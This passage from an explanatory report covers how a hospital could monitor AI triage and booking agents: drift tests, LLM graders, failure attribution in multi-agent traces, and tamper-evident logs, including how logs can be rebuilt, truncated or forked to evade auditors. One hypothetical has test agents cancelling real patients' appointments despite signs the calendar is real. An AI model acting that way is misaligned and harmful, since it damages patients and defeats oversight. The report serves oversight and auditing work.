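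Their paper is a position paper and does not test the scheme in a hospital. It also assumes that the cases within each period are independent, but twenty letters from the same doctor may not be. Still, the need for better monitoring seems clear. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-release monitoring plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

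### When the right answer is late, costly or missing

To calculate the classifier's accuracy, the hospital needs ground truth, the correct answer for each case. Confirming a cancer may take months of tests, and in that time the classifier could misrank thousands of other letters. If a patient moves away or never gets the test, the hospital may never learn the correct answer.

Dolin and colleagues discuss substitutes such as billing codes or an earlier outcome, for example readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These are quicker to obtain but may be inaccurate, and their relationship to the real outcome can also drift. The hospital could also have its clinicians check the letters for which the classifier's confidence is lowest. That may reveal a problem sooner, but difficult letters would be overrepresented, so the sample would not directly give the overall accuracy.

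Automation can remove ground truth that people used to provide through their work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that if radiologists no longer read the X-rays that a model classifies as normal, nobody can compare the model's reports with theirs. It suggests that radiologists continue to report a random selection of these X-rays. The hospital could likewise check a random selection of the letters that the classifier ranks as routine, since these include the urgent cases it has missed.

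Even known outcomes can be misleading when staff have acted on the model's output. Suppose the classifier ranks 100 patients as urgent, and 60 of them would need emergency admission within three months if they had to wait. The hospital sees all 100 early and prevents half of those emergencies. If the hospital counts only emergency admissions as proof that the urgent rank was right, the share of urgent ranks that look right drops from 60% to 30%, although the classifier has not changed. Retraining on these outcomes could start a feedback loop like the one in intensive care, but here the classifier would learn to underestimate the risk.

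A better check is to ask clinicians to rank a random sample of letters without seeing the classifier's ranks. They can judge what rank each letter should have received under the current guidance, regardless of what later happened to the patient.

### How many letters to check

Suppose the hospital knows from a large earlier review that the classifier was right on 95% of letters, and it wants to detect a fall to 92%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 95%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if accuracy has fallen to 92%. The number of letters that clinicians must check is

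n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) / (0.95 − 0.92)]² ≈ 383

where 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the hospital also had to estimate the earlier accuracy from a sample, it would need about 834 letters from each period.

In a study described in *Artificial Authority*, physicians took around ten minutes to assess one AI-written summary of a patient's records. At that speed, assessing 383 letters would take about 64 hours.

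The overall figure could also hide a much larger fall in accuracy on one type of letter. If a tenth of the letters are handwritten and accuracy on those falls from 95% to 65%, overall accuracy falls only to 92%. A random sample of 383 letters would contain only about 38 handwritten ones, so the hospital would have to check more of them to measure their accuracy separately.

Checks on the inputs need no clinicians, so it is tempting to run many of them. But if the hospital runs 20 independent checks a day at the 5% level, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

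1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64% every day. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Running each check at the 0.25% level would reduce the daily chance to about 5%. Over 30 days, however, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be about 78%, and the stricter level would make real drift harder to detect.

### Tests that allow repeated looking

The calculation of 383 letters assumes that the hospital looks at the result once, after the last letter. If someone looks every morning and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%. Sequential tests avoid this problem because their thresholds account for repeated looks.

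One such test starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each letter that a clinician checks. If the classifier was wrong, the score is multiplied by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, because an error is 1.6 times as likely at 92% accuracy as at 95%. If the classifier was right, the factor is 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97. At 95% accuracy, the average factor is exactly 1:

0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × (0.92/0.95) = 0.08 + 0.92 = 1

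A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every letter and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however long the monitoring continues. If accuracy is 92% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 400 letters on average, compared with about 50 if accuracy is 80%.

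The weakness of this test is that a long good period counts against a later alarm. After 1,000 letters at 95% accuracy, the score would typically be around 0.001, and it would take hundreds of extra letters to recover from there. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by adding the logarithms of the factors and returning to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + s(t))

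Here s(t) is about +0.47 for an error and −0.03 for a correct rank. The chart reacts faster to a new problem, but it no longer has the lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. The hospital has to choose a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous audits, which could be based on sequential methods, in which auditors would act once the estimated risk of a breach became too high. For example, if the classifier is right on 93% of 300 sampled letters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 96%, so an auditor could not yet tell whether the classifier meets a required minimum of 92%. Their paper reports no experiments.

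### What monitors have found in hospitals

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that process medical images and together run over 10,000 times a week. One of the most useful measures was how often each algorithm ran. The weekly count fell to zero for two of them. One stopped because the routing software no longer recognised a type of scan after its description changed, and the other because changes to the technical systems had cut off the supply of images. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

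Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing on images from new scanners. The staff who reported the failures saw no pattern, because each case looked different. An annual review found that the scanners often produced very large images with thin slices, which the algorithm could not process. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries without the algorithm and 19 minutes with it. The clinic stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

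Most of these faults left no output, which makes them easy to count. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that people have to spot outputs that are complete but wrong, and they do not estimate how many went unnoticed. The referral hospital could likewise start by counting the letters that enter and leave each step.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that needs no ground truth. The researchers ran two commercial AI products on 898 old chest X-rays from one UK NHS trust and 564 from another. For each type of finding, a CUSUM chart compared how often the product reported it with the rate expected for the patients' age and sex. The researchers set each threshold by simulating 5,000 stable sequences, so that the false-alarm risk was about 5%.

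At the first trust, the charts signalled changes in three findings for one product and in one finding for the other. Some of these may have been false alarms, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for multiple testing. They could not produce charts for the second trust because the platform had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days. An auditor investigating an eight-week wait would face the same problem.

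The monitor also tracked how often staff agreed with the AI. Agreement was stable at the first trust, but at the second the odds of agreement rose by about 8% with each of ten sessions. Without ground truth, the researchers could not tell whether the staff had learned to trust a good product or had stopped checking it carefully. If clerks start correcting the model less often, the hospital should therefore be cautious about concluding that it has improved.

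### When another model grades the output

The hospital's language model writes free text, so "suspected bowel cancer" and "possible colorectal tumour" may both be correct. Testing the length or wording of its answers would not reveal whether it had left out a diagnosis. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that hospitals expect a conventional model to decline as their patients diverge from its training data, but that this assumption about drift does not straightforwardly apply to general-purpose models. The paper proposes monitoring a model's capabilities instead of each task separately.

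Many organisations now use a second language model as a grader. The hospital could give the grader each letter and its extracted row and ask whether the row is correct. In the study described in *Artificial Authority*, the grader took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took ten minutes.

The grader's mistakes distort the score, however. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct rows that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong rows that it rejects. The expected raw score p and the corrected accuracy are

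p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic rates for a grader that assessed 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and an assistant that answers questions about surgery. The grader accepted 94.6% of the responses that physicians considered correct and rejected 90.2% of those they considered incorrect. A grader with these rates would give a raw score of about 90.4% to a language model that is right on 95% of letters. If the hospital compared that with an earlier score of 95% from clinicians, the model would appear to have become worse when it had not.

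The correction removes this bias but not the extra noise. At 92% accuracy, the raw score would be about 87.8%, so a real fall of 3 points appears as a fall of about 2.5 points. The hospital would need around 900 graded letters to detect it instead of 383, even if it knew the grader's error rates exactly. But it has to estimate those rates from rows that people have also checked. A random sample of 300 rows would contain only about 15 wrong ones, too few to measure reliably how often the grader catches an error.

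### How reliable the graders are

Collaco and colleagues' grader assigned each exchange to one of four categories and matched the physicians' choice in 93.1% of exchanges. The task was narrow, and the grader had detailed rules and approved clinical guidance. It still accepted 35 of the 357 responses that physicians had judged incorrect. The grader and the assistant also used the same underlying model, so they may miss some of the same errors.

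*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for six open-weight models grading German hospital texts. In letters to cancer patients, the share of clinically harmful errors found ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the combination of model and instructions. The combination that found the most also agreed least with the experts overall, probably because it flagged many acceptable passages. When the task was to choose the better of two discharge summaries, replacing the experts with a model changed 41.7% of the winners. A hospital therefore needs to test a grader on its own texts, in its own language.

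Simple agreement is a poor measure for such a test. If 95% of rows are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with clinicians 95% of the time and catches no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the grader that accepts everything, both are 0.95, so κ = 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 graders, including leading models from early 2026. On a widely used set of chatbot answers, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every grader. Part of the gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. Two graders gave almost the same verdicts when rerun but strongly favoured an answer because of its position, so consistency alone is not evidence of accuracy.

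Asking the same grader several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that one small model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes software that continually generates new questions and expected answers from patients' notes to test a hospital's assistant. The monitor can then compare each of the assistant's answers with the expected one. However, the generated questions may be easier than those that staff ask, and some of the expected answers may be wrong.

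A monitor that relies on a grader can also raise an alarm because the grader has changed. Yang and colleagues point out that a new grader can change the score even when the outputs are identical. The software that parses the grader's verdicts can also change the score. In one of their experiments, that software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer, and they had not kept the raw responses, so they could not tell how often this happened. The hospital should store the grader's version, instructions and full responses with every score. Before switching graders, it should have the old and new ones assess the same stored rows, so that an auditor can tell a change in the grader from a change in the pipeline.

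## Finding the step that went wrong in a long record

A monitor can show the hospital that its bookings have become less reliable, and a trace can show what happened in one bad run. Someone still has to work out from the trace which component was responsible for the failure and which step was decisive. Researchers call this task failure attribution.

Suppose the hospital replaces its single booking agent with a team of four agents. In one run of 150 steps, an urgent patient gets an appointment eight weeks away. Four of the steps matter:

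| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Records agent | Read a row marked "urgent" but reported the patient as "routine" |
| 13 | Coordinator | Told the booking agent to find a routine appointment |
| 40 | Booking agent | Booked a date eight weeks away |
| 95 | Checking agent | Compared the date with the limit for routine patients and accepted it |

The harm becomes visible with the booking at step 40, but the booking agent followed its instructions. An auditor has to read back 28 steps to find the mistake that caused the harm.

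### A definition based on changing one step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. To test a mistake by agent i at step t, replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones. Call the new run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

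Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. In the hospital's run, a correct report at step 12 would have led to an early appointment. A proper check at step 95 might also have saved the patient, but step 12 came first, so the records agent is responsible under the definition.

The same researchers built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed attempts by 127 agent systems to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each attempt. This took them about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per attempt, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

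The researchers then tried three ways of having a language model read the record. In the all-at-once method, the model gets the whole record and names the agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. For a record of 150 steps, all-at-once needs one call to the model, step-by-step needs up to 150, and binary search needs about eight. But if the model picks the wrong half early in a binary search, it can no longer find the mistake.

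The best scores in 2025, now out of date, were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step that went wrong, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

### Where accuracy stands now

Newer methods mostly improve on these results by choosing what the model reads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe DuoTrace, which first learns what successful runs look like. It then gives each step of a failed run a score,

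R = Z + α · max(0, Z − Z_parent)

where Z here measures how unusual the step is compared with the rest of the run, Z_parent is the same measure for the step that called it, and α is a weight. A step therefore ranks high if it is odd in itself or much odder than the step before it in the chain of calls. DuoTrace keeps the top 20% of steps, along with the steps directly above and below them in that chain, and passes them to a language model for the final decision.

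When combined with CORRECT, a method that guides the model with patterns from past errors, DuoTrace identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 50.0%. CORRECT alone identified the agent in 62.5% and the step in 41.9%.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues report in *Defa* (2026) 72.3% and 52.7% for a method that maps which steps used information from which others. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* while comparing two rankings, and at step 19 the system counted five shared films instead of six. The table was correct and step 19 only repeated the wrong count, so the method traced the error to step 16, as the human experts had.

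It would be unwise to conclude from scores of 50.0% and 52.7% that one method is better. The gap is five runs out of 184, and the two teams used different underlying models, which can matter as much as the method. In the DuoTrace study and a later comparison, CORRECT's step score on these runs ranged from 41.3% to 44.6%, depending on the model.

Recent frontier models also do far better than those of 2025, without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five of them directly, and the models identified the step that went wrong in 43% to 52% of the shorter Who&When runs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones.

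Their main experiment was on small open-weight models, which often hold more information about the failure than their answers reveal. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of one such model, Qwen 7B, found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. But the classifier was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, and the prompted model was not, so that training may explain part of the gap. The hospital could not use this technique on a rented model because it cannot see the model's internal activity.

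Scores are much lower on long records. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from tasks such as programming and travel planning, with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error. The paper's own method, RCTA, checks whether a suspicious step introduced an error or merely carried out a faulty instruction, the same distinction as between steps 12 and 40 at the hospital. It found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%. The second figure is only 10.8 percentage points higher than the 40.3% that would result from always naming the role most often responsible in each type of task.

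*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) focuses on using fewer tokens. The method starts from the final result and works backwards, following handovers between agents and any distinctive number or phrase that recurs. It found the exact step in up to 23.6% of the LongRCA runs, using about 22,000 tokens a run. The closest competing method in that test reached 21.8% but used about 212,000. On Who&When, CoLFA reached 46.7%. The paper does not compare CoLFA with RCTA, and the two used different models, so CoLFA's 23.6% and RCTA's 24.1% on LongRCA do not show which is better.

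Scores are much higher on a third benchmark, Who&When Pro. On 300 of its text-based runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step that went wrong in 80.3%. It named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs where that question applied.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps | Source of the errors | Best exact-step score reported above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22 | Ordinary failures | 52.7% |
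| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 | Planted by researchers | 80.3% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156 | Ordinary failures | 24.1% |

These scores cannot be ranked against one another. In Who&When Pro, researchers planted the errors in short runs, some runs have several accepted answers, and even the plain all-at-once method scores around 70%. Five older methods using the same model scored 30% to 36% on Who&When and 3% to 13% on LongRCA, but the two differ in their tasks and in how the agents are organised, as well as in length.

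None of the three benchmarks covers a pipeline like the hospital's, where scanning software, a classifier and agents work in sequence. The hospital should therefore test any tool on failures from its own pipeline before relying on it. Until then, it could use a tool's answer only to decide where a person starts reading, because a tool that finds half of the decisive steps sends the reader to the wrong place half the time.

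### Fuller records help more than re-running

The step that went wrong is hard to find partly because records are incomplete. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete records, and removed parts of each record to see how much accuracy fell.

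| What the reader had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Fuller records raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 76% is the relative gain. Inputs matter most for finding the step that went wrong, but tracing software leaves them out by default. If the hospital had kept only outputs, its auditor would see that the records agent wrote "routine" but not that it had just read a row marked "urgent".

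Chen and colleagues also let the reader re-run the system from a suspected step to test its guess. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed component accuracy. The small gain suggests that re-running helps mainly when the right step is already one of the suspected steps.

Knowing the correct answer to the original task also helped the reader. Without the answer, step accuracy on the complete records fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The hospital's auditor would usually know the correct answer, because the two-week rule specifies what should have happened.

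### Why there may be no single decisive step

An exact-step score treats each failure as having one right answer, but the benchmarks define that answer differently. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching mistakes, they count the run as recoverable until that agent fails to catch the mistake. Suppose the hospital's checking agent had the job of comparing each booking with the original row. Under their rule, the decisive step would be 95 and the checking agent would be responsible, whereas under the Who&When rule, the decisive step is 12 and the records agent is responsible.

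Both answers are reasonable, but they lead to different repairs. The first suggests a better check, which might catch other mistakes too, and the second suggests a more accurate reader. An auditor should state which rule they used before naming anyone.

The formal definition behind Who&When also has a weakness, because it allows the later steps to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness" after a mistake is corrected. Taken literally, this would make almost any mistake decisive, since a run whose remaining steps are all correct will usually succeed. A harmless slip at step 3 could then be labelled the decisive mistake instead of the misread row at step 12. Human annotators avoid this by judging which mistakes mattered, but they don't always agree on those judgements.

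In a real re-run, the later agents may also make mistakes. If a separate fault had made the calendar hide every early appointment, correcting only the report at step 12 would not help the patient, and neither would repairing only the calendar. No single correction would turn this failure into a success, although both faults contributed to it.

Re-running the task once with a correction also proves little, because agents can act differently each time. The hospital would have to run the original and corrected versions repeatedly on a copy of the calendar. If the patient got an early appointment in 2 of 20 original runs and 18 of 20 corrected ones, the auditor would have good evidence that step 12 caused the failure. If the figures were 14 and 15, the original failure may have been mostly bad luck. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies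 would make the runs succeed.

An obvious mistake may not be the cause of a failure. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 runs by agents that research difficult questions online and found errors in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. They did not count failed searches or mistakes that the agent had corrected, so these errors had affected the path to the answer. An auditor who finds an error in a failed booking should check whether the same error occurs in successful ones.

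### What happens when several people read the same record

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that focuses on disagreement between experts. Three experts independently read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%.

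Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In the paper's example, one reader expects the system to search the web first and treats starting with code as the error, while another accepts it. But a step may also get only one vote because two experts overlooked it or one was careless, and the percentages do not distinguish between these explanations.

In and colleagues keep all the votes and rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They score a model by how closely its ranking matches the experts' ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. With three attempts per run, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 0.79 on automatically generated agent systems and 0.44 on a hand-built one whose runs were longer. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to about 0.82 and 0.50.

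The researchers conclude that earlier results were poor largely because benchmarks accepted only one answer. That explains some of the problem, but their measure gives partial credit, so its scores cannot be compared with exact-step accuracy. The score of 0.44 on the hand-built system also leaves much room for improvement.

The LongRCA annotators also had difficulty agreeing on a single answer. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of the pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed cases that remained ambiguous. RCTA's 24.1% looks less poor next to the annotators' 40.3%, though the first figure measures a method's agreement with the settled answer and the second measures agreement between two people.

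For a serious case, the hospital could have two people read the record separately and list every step they consider a cause, with reasons. If both name step 12 but only one names step 95, the report should include both steps and show how many readers named each.

### When the earliest cause is not the whole explanation

An auditor who names only the earliest cause can miss something important, even when everyone agrees on that cause. Suppose the hospital tests its booking agents with instructions that say the calendar is simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected them to the real one. The agents cancel several patients' appointments, although the calendar's replies contain signs that the patients are real.

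A correct set-up would have prevented the cancellations, and agents that took those signs seriously might have prevented them too. Investigators who followed the rule of choosing the earliest cause would choose the set-up, because it was in place before the agents took their first step. If they stopped there, they would learn nothing about the agents' conduct.

To judge that conduct, the auditor needs to know what the agents had seen before they acted. A list of their actions could show that they cancelled the appointments, but it might not show whether they had seen signs that the calendar was real and dismissed them, or had seen no such signs.

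### When only the text survives

All these methods need a record of the run, and sometimes there is none. Nian and colleagues point out that people routinely copy agents' output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which strips away the details of how it was produced. When several companies supply the agents, each company may hold only part of the trace. Suppose four of the hospital's agents write a summary of a patient's case together, a clerk pastes it into an email, and the original trace is later lost. An auditor who finds a wrong sentence in the email then has no indication of which agent wrote it.

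Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose implicit execution tracing, which hides the author's identity in the choice of words. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it may write next. A reader would not notice, but an auditor who holds the keys can test which one fits a passage best. For each agent a and position t in the text, the auditor calculates

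f(t, a) = (x(t, a) + … + x(t + w − 1, a)) / w

where x measures how well one token fits the agent's key and w is the number of tokens in a sliding window. Averaging over the window is necessary because one word reveals very little. Where the best-fitting key changes, the auditor infers that another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right author. Two language models guessing from the text alone scored below 33%. The hidden signal had no significant effect on the agents' performance on two sets of mathematics problems.

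Identifying the agent that caused a failure is harder than identifying the agent that wrote a passage. The researchers tested failure attribution on Who&When with the three original prompting methods. With the agents' names in place, these methods identified the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of the runs that carried the hidden signal. When the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to between 21.51% and 24.45% with the signal to recover them, and to between 0% and 4.17% without it. The technique therefore recovers part of the accuracy lost when names are missing, but an auditor who relied on it would still blame the wrong agent in about three cases out of four.

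The hospital would also have to install the method before anything went wrong, and every agent would have to use it. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it.

Bookings are also hard to watermark. *TRACE* (2026) explains that text watermarks are largely lost when an agent's decisions become structured records of tool calls. A text watermark is a signal hidden in word choices, and while a paragraph about a patient involves hundreds of these, a calendar entry with a patient number and a date involves almost none. Some researchers have instead tried to hide the signal in the agent's choice of actions, but often only one tool is suitable, and pushing the agent towards another would spoil the task.

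Even if the auditor recovered the author of every sentence, the text would not show when a clerk approved the booking or what the calendar returned. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that recovering authorship cannot repair an altered record or check whether an action followed a rule.

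## Showing that a record has not been altered

Even if the hospital's trace survives in full, somebody may have changed it. The hospital controls its own log and would look better if the entry for the late booking showed a clerk's approval. An auditor reading that entry in June needs to know whether it is what the software wrote in March.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Most tamper-evident logs use cryptographic hashes. SHA-256, a common choice, turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a very different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

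Hashing each entry separately would not be enough, because someone who edits an entry could replace its hash too. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the hospital's log contains the three entries below, shown with invented four-character hashes, and someone later changes the approval in entry 2 from "none" to "clerk 7".

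| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 March, 14:22: classifier ranks letter 48213 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | 23 March, 09:15: agent books 18 May, approval "none" | 7be0 | 93d5 |
| 3 | 23 March, 09:16: agent sends the patient a confirmation | c258 | 1f6a |

The auditor's software recalculates the hash of entry 2, gets 93d5 and finds that it does not match the stored 7be0. The person who made the edit could replace the stored hash with 93d5, but then the hash of entry 3 would come out as 1f6a instead of the stored c258. To hide the edit, they would have to replace every later hash as well.

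The software must also write each entry in the same format every time. Otherwise, merely changing the order of the fields would set off a false alarm. The system described in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) therefore converts every entry to a standard form before hashing it.

### Rebuilding or shortening the chain

Computing a hash requires no secret key, so anyone who can write to the log can rebuild the whole chain, and the new chain would pass every check. Shaw cites a tool that verifies about 126,000 log entries a second. At that speed, recalculating the hashes for a year of the hospital's log, about 600,000 entries, would take about five seconds.

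Removing the newest entries is even easier, because all the remaining links still match. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which its log exposed edited entries and forged signatures but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw studied a service that decides whether an agent may call a tool and records each decision. In one experiment, the service's database was set to confirm entries before saving them to disk, as some operators do for speed. Shaw crashed the database in each of five runs. Afterwards, the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out were missing, yet every chain still passed verification.

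To detect either problem, the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept where the log's owner cannot change them. If the auditor had received c258 on 23 March, a rebuilt chain with 1f6a in its place would not match.

### Append-only storage and signatures

Append-only storage lets users and programs add new entries but not change or delete old ones. This stops a booking clerk or a faulty program from altering the log. An administrator may still be able to lift the restriction or replace the entire store.

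Digital signatures make it harder to rebuild the chain. The logging software signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who can edit the database but does not have the private key cannot produce valid signatures for the new hashes. The hospital has the key, though, so it could rewrite its log and sign it again. An intruder who takes over the server that holds the key could do the same. In the design of *aiAuthZ* (2026), the machine that runs the agent holds no keys, which should at least stop a hijacked agent from signing entries.

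Some schemes regularly replace the private key and destroy the old one, so someone who steals the key in June cannot sign entries for March. This works against outsiders, but a dishonest administrator could secretly keep the old keys.

Nian and colleagues point out that a signature protects a record only from the time it is signed. If the hospital first signed its March entries in June, the auditor would have no guarantee that they had not been changed before then.

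### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A regulator investigating the late booking should not have to read other patients' entries. But with a plain chain, the hospital could connect the booking to the latest hash only by supplying every later entry.

A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. For four entries A, B, C and D,

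root = H( H(H(A) ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(H(C) ‖ H(D)) )

To prove that B belongs to the tree, the hospital supplies B, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D. The regulator hashes B, joins the result with the hash of A, and hashes the pair. It then joins that hash with the combined hash of C and D and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root, B is in the tree.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. A tree of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so proving that one entry belongs takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The hospital would need about 21 months to produce that many entries.

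The regulator still has to get the root from a source other than the hospital. The proof also does not show whether the tree contains every booking. A dishonest owner could build two trees and give different roots to different readers, who would find out only by comparing roots. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, also uses consistency proofs, which show that a newer tree contains everything in an older one.

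### Witnesses, public logs and attested hardware

An outside witness can keep the latest hash or root. The hospital might send it to a neighbouring hospital every hour, along with the number of entries, without revealing anything about its patients. If the hospital later changed an entry that the hash covered, the auditor could detect the change. Entries written since the last hash was sent could still be changed without detection, and by the end of each hour there would be about 70 of them on average. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet protected by a signed checkpoint.

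| Measure | What it adds | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent witness | A copy of the hash that the hospital cannot change | The witness keeps its copy safe and does not collude with the hospital |
| Public log | A hash that many people can see and compare | The log stays available and shows everyone the same contents |
| Attested hardware | A processor that isolates the logging program from the machine's administrator and signs a statement identifying the program | The chip, its maker, the logging program and the data that reaches it |

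A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, can serve as the public log. Both *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) propose anchoring records of agents' actions this way. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* treats the anchor as an addition to ordinary logging, which the hospital would still need in order to reconstruct what happened.

Even with public anchoring, the hospital could keep two logs, one with the clerk's approval and one without it, publish hashes of both from different accounts, and later present whichever log suited it. The auditor and the hospital should therefore agree in advance on which account the hospital will use.

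Attested hardware protects the logging program while it runs. *Right to History* (2026) describes a logging program for personal AI agents and suggests running it inside SGX or TDX, two of Intel's technologies for isolating software. The program already protects against untrusted agents, and running it this way would also protect against attackers with privileged control of the machine. An administrator could still cut off the program's input, and a flaw in the chip could undermine the isolation.

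### Missing and false entries

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the auditor still needs the hospital's calendar as a second source on the agent's bookings. The service that Shaw tested reduces this problem by saving each decision before it answers the agent. If it cannot save the decision, it gives no permission. Depending on the settings, the agent's software then either blocks the call or lets it run and stores a note that a decision is missing. Blocking calls could delay urgent appointments at the hospital when the log breaks, while letting them run would leave gaps in the evidence.

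Shaw interrupted the database, network, storage and other components in 13 different ways. Shaw's software sent 155,946 requests over 70 runs, five of them without a fault. Every decision that came back was in the log exactly once. But the log also contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit, when the agent's software would normally have stopped waiting. An entry that permits a booking therefore does not prove that the agent made the booking. Shaw also assumed that the operator was honest and that every call went through the service.

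The chain does not detect entries that were false when they were recorded. If the records agent misreads "urgent" as "routine", the chain preserves the wrong word. It also preserves an approval that someone enters with a colleague's password. Staff should correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, so that the auditor can see both.

Timestamps can be false too, because they usually come from the hospital's own clock. If a witness received a hash on 23 March, the auditor knows that the entries it covers existed by then, but not whether the software wrote them at the recorded times.

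### What the protection costs

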